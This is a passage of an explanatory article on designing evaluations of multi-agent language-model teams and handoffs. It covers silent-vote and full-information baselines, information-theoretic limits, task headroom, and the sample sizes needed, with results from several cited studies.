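# How to design evaluations that detect gains from multi-agent coordination and handoffs between models

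## What counts as a gain from passing information between agents

A multi-agent system built on language models divides one task among several agents. Each agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that works in its own context, with or without tools such as a search engine. The context is the text the model can read when it produces its next output, which consists of its instructions, the documents it was given, and what it has written so far. Information in one agent's context reaches another agent only if a person or a piece of software copies it across. Agents can exchange messages while working side by side, or pass information at a handoff, the point where one agent or context stops and another continues from what was passed on. An evaluation of coordination tests whether this copying improves the result.

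Suppose five agents have to name the cause of a warehouse fire. Each reads a different part of the file: the witness statements, the alarm log, the electrician's report, the insurance correspondence or the staff rota. No single part is enough to identify the cause. The agents write to each other for a few rounds and then answer. The team's score is the share of correct answers over a few hundred such files.

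### Three comparisons

Whether coordination helped depends on what one sets beside that score.

The communication gain is the team's score minus the score of the same agents, with the same evidence and resources, when they pass nothing to each other. In this baseline, called a non-communicating pool, each agent reads its own part of the evidence and answers, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines the five answers into one.

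The shortfall from full information is the score of a single agent that reads all five parts (the full-information agent) minus the team's score.

A matched-budget comparison also uses a single agent, but gives both sides the same amount of a named resource. That resource is usually tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers bill for. A buyer can use this comparison to decide whether a team is worth running at a given price.

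An example with invented scores shows how these differ. One agent with one part of the file scores 0.30. A vote of five agents that don't communicate scores 0.32, the communicating team scores 0.60, and an agent with the whole file scores 0.85. The communication gain is 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28, and the shortfall is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. The full gap between the vote and the agent with the whole file is 0.53, of which the team recovered 0.28/0.53, or 53%. These scores don't settle the budget question because they come without token counts. If the agent with the whole file used no more tokens than the five agents did together, it is the better choice. If it used twice as many, its score on the team's budget is still unknown.

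Each of these comparisons is misleading when reported alone. A developer who reports only 0.30 against 0.60 can claim that coordination doubles accuracy, although the lone agent had a fifth of the evidence and a single attempt. The vote accounts for only 0.02 of the rise here, but finding that out requires running the vote. A critic who reports only 0.60 against 0.85 can claim that teams lose to single agents, which is true but of little use to an organisation whose file does not fit into one context, or whose departments may not read each other's papers. Reporting only the gain of 0.28 leaves out that the agents together held enough evidence to gain another 0.25. The 53% also needs to be reported with the scores behind it, because a team that moves from 0.80 to 0.8265 under a ceiling of 0.85 also recovers 53%, and a few hundred questions would hardly distinguish that gain from luck.

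Published headline results sometimes rest on one comparison. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research study of 180 agent configurations, Kim and Liu (2026) reported that a team under a central orchestrator did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial reasoning, and that every kind of team did 39–70% worse on a planning task. These are relative changes from the single agent's score. The study also ran independent agents that never communicate, and subtracting their score from a team's score gives a measure of what the messages contributed.

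Other experiments come closer to the full set. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) set agents 65 group decision tasks in which each agent holds facts that the others lack. They scored the agents before discussion, after discussion, and with all the facts in one context. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of 15 models in discussion, scored 0.217 before discussion, 0.671 after it, and 0.981 with all the facts. Its communication gain was 0.454 and its shortfall 0.310, so discussion recovered about 59% of the possible improvement. GPT-5-Nano's score fell by 0.004 after discussion. The score before discussion is the average of the agents' separate answers, so it corresponds to the 0.30 in the invented example, not the 0.32 from the vote.

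In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) ran the silent vote on a task of the same type, using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Five silent agents scored 0.077, five debating agents scored 0.182, and one agent with all the evidence scored 0.925. The communication gain is 0.105, about an eighth of the gap between the silent agents and the single agent. But each question had four options, so random guessing would score 0.25. A team can therefore show a positive communication gain and still do worse than chance. The single agent also used only 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate, so its higher score on this task did not come from a larger token budget.

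### Voting, the simplest rival to a team

A language model normally picks each next token partly at random, so asking it the same question several times yields different lines of reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this variation in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They drew 40 answers to each question and kept the most frequent one, a method they named self-consistency. With Google's PaLM-540B, the share of correct answers on a set of grade-school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, even though no attempt had access to any other.

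A majority vote amplifies the most common answer, even if it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. With more than two options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves, for an idealised model of agents, that the vote approaches certainty of being right as the number of agents grows, provided the correct answer is the most probable single answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, where the facts that everyone shared favoured a decoy, a silent pool of 30 calls scored 0.010, while five agents scored 0.077. In the warehouse fire case, the vote combines the agents' verdicts without sharing their evidence, which is why the invented score rises only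 from 0.30 to 0.32.

Voting is the simplest alternative to passing information between agents because it needs only copies of a model and a rule for counting their answers. An evaluation of debate can include a vote without running the models again, by counting the answers the agents gave before their first exchange. Choi and colleagues counted votes this way, with five agents on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.721 alone, 0.738 in the best of nine debate formats, and 0.769 by a vote without debate. The best debate format scored 0.017 higher than a single agent but 0.031 lower than the vote. The second model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern, with 0.620 alone, 0.699 in its best debate format and 0.724 by vote.

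The choice of baseline has reversed many published results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined earlier comparisons, including 123 in which a multi-agent system beat a single pass by one agent and a baseline of repeated samples was also available. In 53 of these, the multi-agent system had no lead over the repeated samples. Most of those 53 leads over a single pass had been within the noise, and six of the nine studies re-examined were sceptical audits, so the proportion does not estimate how often this happens across the field.

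Voting requires answers that can match, which rules out essays and most code. For those tasks, the baseline without communication is the best of several independent attempts, as ranked by an automatic test or scorer. If another model call reads all the attempts and writes a new answer, the system no longer qualifies as this baseline, because information has passed between agents and the system therefore communicates under the definition in *PACE*.

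### What silence, full information and equal budgets mean in practice

Comparing teams with and without communication measures the gain from communication only if the agents in the control exchange no information. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) describes teams of programming agents under a lead agent, in which every agent received a tool for messaging any other running agent. The messages did not raise scores. Two of the three models tested stayed the same within noise, and the weakest lost 4.4–7.1 points. But the lead already received each worker's outcome without the tool, and the messages mostly repeated it as status reports. The experiment therefore measured the value of adding a second channel. Measuring what the workers' results contributed would require a control in which the lead never sees them.

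*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to treat the full-information agent as a ceiling. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Since the team computes M from C alone, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. So an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. But a real model may miss a line in a long file that an agent with a fifth of the file would have caught. The team can then score higher than the full-information agent, which makes the shortfall negative, so the full-information agent's score has to be measured too.

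A positive shortfall also has several possible causes. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three: the message format may not preserve the information the answer needs, the senders may fail to pick out the relevant evidence, or the recipients may misuse what they receive. The total shortfall alone does not show which of these to fix.

Whether a team of agents beats a single agent can depend on the size of the budget. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), five agents shared findings while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions. Over 25 games the teams solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents that did not communicate. On one game, LP85, the team succeeded in 65% of trials, while a single agent with five times the normal allowance of moves never got above 10% at any level. When the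 five agents had to divide one agent's allowance, the team solved nothing past the first level and did worse than a single agent with the same total. A report that a team beats one agent on an equal budget therefore has to state the size of that budget.

### The same scheme for handoffs

Suppose a single agent works through the fire file, and after three parts its context is full or the developer switches to a cheaper model, so a successor takes over. The successor can start with no note, with a note (a short written summary), or with the trajectory, which is the full record of its predecessor's reasoning, actions and observations. In a fourth case, there is no handoff, and the original agent does the whole job in one context.

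| What passes | Team working side by side | Handoff over time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same agents in silence, with a vote or other fixed rule | The successor works without a note |
| A selection | The agents exchange messages | The successor reads a note |
| Everything | One agent reads all the evidence | The successor reads the full trajectory |
| No division of the work | The same single agent | One agent that never stopped |
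| Equal spending | One agent with the team's budget | A fresh start that also bears the cost of the abandoned work |

The communication gain of a handoff is the score with a note minus the score without one. The handoff loss is the score of an agent that kept its whole history minus the score of agents that inherited only notes. The full-trajectory condition, in which the successor gets the full record, splits this loss into two parts. The loss from changing agents is the uninterrupted agent's score minus this successor's score. The loss from summarising is this successor's score minus the score of a successor with only the note.

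KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, ran most of these conditions on real software bugs. They interrupted a coding agent, froze its files, and gave successors the files alone, one of two kinds of note, or the full record. A successor running the same model, Qwen, solved 46.4% of cases from the files alone, 51.4% with a free-form summary, and 52.5% with the full record. The gain from the notes was not statistically significant for this model, though the summary cut the median number of steps from 99 to 53. No condition let the original agent continue without interruption, so these figures measure the gain from notes but not the loss from the handoff. Even the successors without a note inherited edited files, which carry a good deal of information.

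For that reason, *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) added a restart that also discarded the files. When a stronger Claude model took over bug fixes from a weaker one, it solved 69.2% with the full record, 72.4% with only the edited files, and 79.2% when it started from scratch. Inheriting more material therefore doesn't always help, and the order of the rows in the table does not indicate how the scores will rank.

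Evaluators can also test a note written by the task's designer to check whether any note could be enough. In the game worlds of *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a reference model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without a note and in 95.8% with the designer's. Selection explains part of this gap, because the test included only worlds where the model usually succeeded with that note and usually failed without it. Still, when an agent's own note fails in these worlds, the length limit and the difficulty of acting on a good note are unlikely causes.

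Even when all these conditions are met, a team may show no gain because the test is flawed. The tasks may be so easy that the silent agents already solve them, the single agent may have had more computation than the team, or every agent may have read the same evidence, so that their messages contained no new facts.

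## Why tasks with one source of information cannot show a gain from pooled evidence

Suppose each of the five agents in the warehouse fire case receives the whole file instead of one part of it. The agents can write to each other, but their messages can only contain facts the recipient has already read, or conclusions from those facts. The team might still score higher than a single agent because it did more computation or because a long file is hard to read in one go, but not because it pooled evidence, since every agent had all the evidence from the start.

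### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much reading a text X reduces uncertainty about an answer Y on average. It is I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of Y before reading X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose that half of all warehouse fires are arson, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given fire was arson. If a witness reports this correctly 90% of the time, an average of 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the statement, so the statement provides 0.53 bits of information about the cause.

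Now suppose an agent reads the statement and passes on a verdict, but reverses it by mistake one time in ten. The verdict is right if the witness and the agent were both right or both wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. It carries only 0.32 bits of information about the fire. A more careful agent could bring this closer to 0.53 bits but never above it, because the verdict depends on the fire only through the statement. By the data processing inequality, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C) whenever M is computed from C, with or without random choices, and has no other link to Y.

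In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela apply this inequality to a team's messages, M, and a single agent's context, C, which includes the agent's own earlier reasoning. Benchmarks measure accuracy rather than bits of information, so they also compare the error rates achievable from C and M. Whatever rule the team uses to turn its messages into an answer, a reader of C could generate the same messages from C, apply the same rule, and be right equally often. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M. It may be lower, since C can contain details that the messages left out.

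An ideal reader who has the original text C gains nothing from also reading the messages M. The messages contain no further information about the answer Y, so I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C). A debater who has the whole file and also receives the other debaters' opinions of it is in this situation.

The argument requires that the team has no source the single agent lacks. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) study the same question for delegated decisions in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, summarise that paper's result as showing that a network of agents that receives no new signals from outside can do no better than one ideal decision maker with the same information. The output of a search or a database query can be such a signal. If an evaluator gives a search engine only to the team's members, the inequality no longer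 applies, and the comparison measures access to the search engine as well as communication.

### When private material adds nothing

Tran and Kiela's argument implies that the shortfall from full information can't be negative for ideal readers. It doesn't cover the communication gain, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi addresses with a proposition in *PACE*.

Let X_shared be the material that every agent receives, and let X₁, …, X_K be the private parts, where only agent i receives Xᵢ. Suppose the private parts jointly add no information about the answer Y given the shared material, so I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0. The proposition is that the transcript T of the agents' exchange then adds none either, so I(Y; T | X_shared) = 0.

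An agent computes each message from its own private part, the shared material, earlier messages and some random choices. Since the earlier messages were computed the same way, the whole transcript depends only on the shared material, the private parts and chance. By the data processing inequality, the transcript can't add more information about the answer than the private parts do, and they add none. An ideal reader of the shared material and the transcript is therefore right exactly as often as an ideal reader of the shared material alone. This holds for any number of agents and rounds, and for any rule about who may write to whom.

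The proposition can apply even when the agents' inputs differ. One of Tran and Kiela's team designs assigns the roles of solver, fact extractor, sceptic and second solver. The agents' instructions differ but contain no evidence about the answer. Likewise, one agent in the fire case might be the only one to read the staff rota, but the rota adds nothing if the shared alarm log already settles the cause. Whether an evaluation can detect a gain from pooling depends on how much the private inputs add to the shared material, and giving agents different prompts doesn't guarantee that those inputs add anything.

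### Evidence that works only in combination

The condition in the proposition covers all the private parts jointly, and *PACE* gives an example of why it has to. Three agents each hold one random bit, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The answer is the exclusive or (XOR) of the three bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. One agent's bit, or two agents' bits pooled, gives no information about the answer, because any missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it would change the answer. All three bits together give one bit of information, which is enough to determine the answer.

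An evaluator can screen tasks for this condition by giving a model all the private parts together with the shared material, and comparing its score with that of an agent that has only the shared material. Testing whether each part alone beats guessing would wrongly reject the XOR task, where no single part or pair of parts helps, although the task depends entirely on pooling. Adding up the value of separate parts can also overstate the gain from pooling. If two agents hold copies of the same alarm log, each copy is informative alone, but the two together contain no more information than one.

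Chu and Shen tested real models on a similar problem in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. With two equally likely types, each agent alone can only estimate a 50% chance that the order and the delivery match. Sharing these estimates leaves both agents at 50%, but they can determine whether the connectors match if they share the types.

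The actual test cases also had requirements for capacity and temperature, so the agents' estimates were sometimes informative. But a formula that combined the estimates and corrected for shared evidence gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases for each of three models. When the agents passed on the specifications themselves, the same models got all 60 right. The two Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their errors came from the message format, not from poor estimates.

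In a related task with noisy sensors, the loss predicted by information theory was within 0.020 nats (about 0.029 bits) of the loss measured for the larger Qwen model across nine settings. Probability reports did work when three agents read separate sensors with independent errors. A debate in which agents exchange only verdicts and confidence levels can therefore fail even when the agents have plenty of information to pool.

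### How a team can gain without new evidence

Both proofs apply to ideal readers, who draw every conclusion a text supports, but real readers miss some. For example, a long number determines its prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information, yet it still helps a reader who can't factor the number. Language models are often in this position, so extra work on the same text can raise their scores. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore doesn't use the proposition to rank debate against voting when both use the same number of tokens, and treats the ranking as something to measure.

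*PACE* compared debate with voting on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models in which every agent reads the same question. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B that debated for three rounds scored 0.567 and used 19,571 tokens. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 0.581 and used 13,982 tokens. The estimated difference (debate minus voting) was −0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.065 to 0.035, so a small benefit from debate remains possible. Debate still scored 0.550 when messages about other questions replaced the agents' messages. After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

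A team can also gain from an outside check, such as running a program against its tests. The result is new information, so the proposition no longer applies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to show how much difference a check can make. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, that share changes by (1 − p)a − pb, and over many rounds it moves towards a/(a + b).

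With invented rates of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this level is 0.67, so discussion helps agents that start at 0.5 and harms agents that start at 0.8. If a check accepts every correct revision and blocks nine out of ten harmful ones, b falls to 0.01, the level rises to 0.95, and the agents that started at 0.8 improve. In this model, the two rates stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right, which is unrealistic for agents that tend to follow a majority. Even without that assumption, a single agent that revises its own work could use the same check, so both sides of a comparison need access to it. In an exploratory test on 80 Python tasks with split information and a verifier, debate scored 0.087 higher than the same procedure with irrelevant messages, but the interval ran from −0.013 to 0.188.

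Mixing models can help for a different reason. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which limits what a vote can correct. In a simple case from Anchan and Sen, a single call fails with probability ε, and with probability ρ all the copies repeat the same draw. As the number of voters grows, the vote's error rate levels off at ρε instead of falling to zero. With a failure rate of 5.5% and ρ = 0.12, this limit is about 0.7%.

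Models from different developers may fail on different questions, which would lower this floor. A silent vote would also benefit from this, so the right baseline for a mixed team is a silent pool with the same mix of models. Mixing models doesn't guarantee a large benefit, however. In *PACE*, combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B reduced the correlation between the agents' successes by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.003.

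### One agent against five team designs

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a particular film. They used questions from the FRAMES benchmark and four-link questions from the MuSiQue benchmark. The prompts in their appendix contain the question and no documents, so the models had to recall the facts from training. Every agent in a team ran the same model and saw the same question. The task therefore had one source of information, and any gain had to come from how the system used its computation.

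The single agent received a full budget of thinking tokens, which covered intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. Each team divided the same budget among its members. In the sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps, a separate agent worked on each step, and an aggregator wrote the answer. The other designs were parallel subtasks, the four roles described above, a debate between two agents who criticised each other's answers, and an ensemble in which a judge chose among independent answers.

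The experiment used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table shows average accuracy across the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
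| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

The single agent has the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens up. Its lead over the best team is largest at 1,000 tokens (0.030) and shrinks to 0.003 at 10,000. At 100 tokens, most teams are ahead, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. The Gemini models also didn't keep to the limit. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's sequential team used 281 tokens by Google's count, compared with 84 for the single agent.

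Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is a clear exception to the averages. Debate beat the ordinary single agent there at every budget, for example by 0.470 to 0.419 at 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering raised its score to 0.455, which removed part of that lead.

Tran and Kiela write that a single agent was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except the lowest. Their intervals don't support this for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens. The interval for debate runs from 0.461 to 0.477, above those of both single agents, which end at 0.435 and 0.449. However, debate's reported score of 0.458 falls outside its interval, so the intervals should be read with some caution. The budget was a cap that neither side had to reach. By Google's count, which the paper found unreliable, debate used 6,615 thinking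 tokens and the ordinary single agent used 1,522. More computation is a plausible reason for debate's lead, but pooled evidence is not, because both debaters had the same question and the same training.

The sequential team is a weak test of communication because each agent reads the original question, the full plan and all the earlier outputs, much as a single agent would if it worked in stages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies it as extended thinking for that reason. Debate is a better test of what communication adds, and at 500 tokens and above it trailed the single agent by 0.006 to 0.030 on average.

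An analysis of individual MuSiQue questions shows how a team can correctly answer some that a single agent misses, even without any new facts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, only the sequential team was right on 72 of 1,175 questions, and only the single agent was right on 124. On those 72 questions, the team mentioned about twice as many names in its reasoning as the single agent did, and the correct answer appeared there 41.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the single agent. On the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team again mentioned more names, but the correct answer appeared less often in its reasoning than in the single agent's. The team's wider search turned up some answers that the single agent never considered, but it also led the team away from some that the single agent had found.

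All these models date from 2025 or earlier. To check newer ones, Tran and Kiela ran five Gemini versions on MuSiQue with no limit on thinking. The single agent led the sequential team by 0.039 with Gemini 2 Flash and by at most 0.003 with the other four. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.491 alone and 0.489 as a sequential team. Both scores rose with stronger models, but the team gained no advantage.

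### Damaged reasoning and long contexts

A single agent that uses its context imperfectly is in effect working from a degraded copy of it, and a team's messages may preserve more information than that copy does. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging text in four ways: deleting words, replacing words with a mask symbol, substituting random tokens, and adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics. They used Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Without damage, the single agent scored 0.260 and the sequential team scored 0.229.

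| Type of damage | Light (30%, or 10 sentences) | Medium (50%, or 20 sentences) | Heavy (70%, or 30 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.245 / 0.221 | 0.216 / 0.219 | 0.229 / 0.215 |
| Masking | 0.234 / 0.221 | 0.223 / 0.223 | 0.220 / 0.231 |
| Substitution | 0.243 / 0.217 | 0.231 / 0.223 | 0.200 / 0.225 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.257 / 0.228 | 0.254 / 0.232 | 0.256 / 0.233 |

The team overtook the single agent at 70% masking and 70% substitution. Its 0.003 lead at 50% deletion was within the noise, and it had no lead at 70% deletion. Irrelevant sentences hardly affected either the team or the single agent. Even the leads at 70% masking and substitution are small. If the test used the same 1,175 questions, they amount to about 13 questions for masking and 29 for substitution. The two 95% intervals are clearly separate only for substitution.

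The experiment also doesn't show how a team copes with a file that is too long for one agent to read well. The main text describes damage to the context, but according to the appendix, the procedure altered only the reasoning that the model had just generated, before it wrote its answer. The question stayed intact. In the sequential team, each agent would have written its output after the damage, so the next agent presumably received a readable record of progress. The single agent had no such record. The experiment is therefore evidence that written intermediate results protect against garbled reasoning.

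*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) argues that the longest context any one agent has to process matters more than the total length across agents. Dividing a task shortens that longest context but repeats some information in several places.

Anchan and Sen model this trade-off. Each step of a long task adds text to the context, and g(c) is the negative logarithm of the chance that a step succeeds with c tokens in context. A single agent's total loss is the sum of g over all the steps as its context grows. A chain of agents keeps c small, but each handoff adds a fixed amount to the loss. If g doesn't change with c, handoffs only add loss and the single agent is at least as good at every length, which matches the data processing argument. If g keeps rising, the chain eventually has the lower total loss. With illustrative values for a bookkeeping task, an agent that hands off after every transaction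 overtakes the single agent at 22 transactions.

They then ran a similar task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to keep a running balance through a ledger in which some entries referred back to amounts from 3 to 12 steps earlier. The single agent worked through the ledger in one growing conversation. In the team, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note for its successor. The single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with over 36,000, although the model accepts up to about 131,000. The single agent reached the correct final balance on 49% of ledgers with 20 transactions, 4% of those with 50, and none of those with 100. The team did so on 64%, 18% and 10%, respectively.

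The single agent could see the whole ledger, which was the only source of information, so the team's lead can't have come from pooling evidence. Extra writing doesn't explain all of the lead either. At 100 transactions both sides generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger, though at 20 transactions the team generated twice as many as the single agent. A limit of 512 tokens per step cut off 5.1% of the single agent's calls and hardly any of the team's. The team was still ahead at all three lengths after the affected ledgers were excluded, but only 12 of the 100 pairs remained at the longest length. The experiment covers one small model on one task, and all three lengths are above the predicted crossover at about 10 transactions, so it doesn't show that the single agent wins on short ledgers.

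A pilot with the same model shows how much the measured effect of length depends on the task and the scoring. Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before short arithmetic problems. Wrong results rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%, because the instruction to write that line was at the far end of the context. An evaluator who scored only the arithmetic would conclude that the model handles long contexts well, while one who used the ledger, where each step depends on earlier ones, would conclude the opposite.

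Anchan and Sen recount an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included a task with investors' transactions buried in long price tables. The stronger model, GPT-5, scored 57.0 with a vote over independent attempts and 96.5 with a team designed by an expert, at a cost of $554.82 compared with $478.40. GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1 to 22.6, which suggests that dividing the work doesn't help a model that fails even on the short pieces. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. The expert's team had separate agents for each investor and fixed code that coordinated them, so the expert's knowledge of how to solve the task may account for part of the gain.

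*E-mem* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, reports a similar effect on the LoCoMo benchmark. Performance fell sharply when one model read all the retrieved passages instead of receiving extracts from assistant agents. This test removed one component from the developers' own design, so it doesn't show how well a carefully built single-agent system would have done.

In all these cases, short contexts could produce the benefit without a second agent. Anchan and Sen point out that, in their model, a chain of agents is the same system as a single agent that clears its context between parts of a task and continues from a summary. Without this single-agent version, a test on long inputs can't show that the gain comes from having several agents.

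## Task difficulty, scoring and sample size

Splitting the evidence between agents can't produce a measurable gain if they solve the task without communicating. If five agents that don't communicate name the right cause in 95% of the warehouse fire files, even a perfect team can gain at most 5 points. This gap between the baseline's score and the highest attainable score is called headroom. At the other extreme, if the files lack the document that identifies the cause, no agent can find the answer or pass on anything useful. Either test set would show a communication gain near zero, however well the agents communicated.

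The highest attainable score is usually below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys are wrong. An evaluator can estimate this ceiling by running the full-information agent on a pilot set before building the team. In the fire example, the silent agents scored 0.32 and the full-information agent scored 0.85, which leaves 0.53 to gain. If the full-information agent had scored only 0.36, a team that passed on every fact would probably have gained about 0.04. The reasoning would be too hard for the model, and the evaluator would learn little about communication.

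Difficulty depends on the model as well as the task. Kim and Liu gave the same 20 software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to single agents running different models. GPT-5-nano fixed 5% of them and Gemini 3 Flash fixed 80%, so a team could gain up to 95 percentage points with the first model but only 20 with the second. Tasks built for one generation of models therefore need to be recalibrated for the next. This takes little effort if the tasks come from a generator with adjustable settings, such as the number of documents or reasoning steps. Handoff tests have the same problem. An easy task may end before the planned switch to another model, and the handoff loss disappears in game worlds that agents learn quickly.

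Calibrating task difficulty can create a false gain. Suppose a single agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator keeps only the 50 or so that it failed. A team that is no better than the single agent will solve about 25 of these. That looks like a gain of 50 percentage points over the single agent's recorded score of zero, but the single agent would also solve about 25 on a second attempt. After selecting tasks by their results, the evaluator has to do new runs of both the single agent and the team.

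### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a team and a single agent attempt the same tasks, and each attempt either passes or fails. Let u be the share of tasks that only the team solves and v the share that only the single agent solves. The team's gain is u − v. Tasks that both solve or both fail contribute nothing to it.

Score each task +1 if only the team is right, −1 if only the single agent is right, and 0 otherwise. These scores have mean u − v and variance u + v − (u − v)². Over n tasks, the standard error of the gain is the square root of the variance divided by n. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a gain as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true gain has to be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

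n ≈ 7.85 × [u + v − (u − v)²] / (u − v)².

If 4% of tasks are solved only by the team and 1% only by the single agent, the gain is 3 points and the formula gives about 430 tasks. If the shares are 25% and 10%, the gain is 15 points and about 115 tasks are enough. Other versions of the formula give slightly higher numbers.

In the first case, the result depends on about 21 of the 430 tasks, roughly 17 that only the team solved and 4 that only the single agent solved. The evaluator also pays to run the other 409, which don't show which side is better. Headroom therefore affects cost as well as the size of the possible gain. Replacing tasks that both sides solve with harder ones can improve the comparison more than adding more easy ones.

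The calculation assumes that both sides receive the same tasks. If each side got its own random sample instead, one sample could be harder than the other, so the test would need about 2,600 tasks per side to detect the same 3-point gain, from 80% for the single agent to 83% for the team. When both sides attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, and most of its effect cancels out in the difference.

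The analysis has to preserve this pairing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a paired bootstrap, which draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps both sides' results for each task together, and recalculates the difference. Repeating this many times shows how much the gain would vary across different sets of tasks. The interval for debate against voting on 250 MMLU-Pro questions was about 10 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.6 points. The experiment therefore had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 7 points or more.

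Running each task several times reduces the effect of a model's random choices, but it doesn't replace having more tasks. Five runs on each of 20 bugs give 100 results but cover only 20 bugs. If teams happen to suit those bugs, all five runs will share that bias. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole tasks, with all their runs, instead of individual runs.

### Pass/fail and graded scores

Suppose a fire report has to state five findings: the cause, the place of origin, the time, the device that failed and the party responsible. A single agent gets two right and a team gets four. If a report passes only when all five are right, both fail and the comparison shows no difference. A graded score based on the fraction of correct findings gives the single agent 0.4 and the team 0.8.

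Pass/fail scoring can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed. If messages between agents raise the success rate per step from 50% to 70%, the pass rate rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%. A smaller improvement per step, from 90% to 95%, raises the pass rate from 35% to 60%.

Graded scores can also reduce the number of tasks needed. If the difference in graded scores averages 0.10 per task with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same calculation gives about 50 tasks. But partial credit may have no practical value, since a software patch that passes nine of ten tests can still break the program. An evaluator who cares about finished work should report the pass rate alongside the graded score, and choose the main measure before seeing the results.

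Even with a suitable measure, how large a gain looks depends on the scale used to report it. GPT-5-nano scored 5% alone and 35% with a centralised team, a gain of 30 points, or 6 of 20 bugs, which a report could also present as a 600% improvement. Equal improvements in odds also produce smaller point gains near the top of the scale. Doubling the odds of success raises a score of 50% to 67%, but a score of 95% to only 97.4%.

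Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore combines published comparisons on a log-odds scale. Against baselines that used repeated sampling or matched the team on a resource, the pooled result was −0.195, or about 18% lower odds of success for the team. That difference lowers a 50% success rate by about 5 percentage points and a 95% success rate by about 1 point. The estimate is exploratory because many comparisons share a baseline.

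### When discussion starts to lower accuracy

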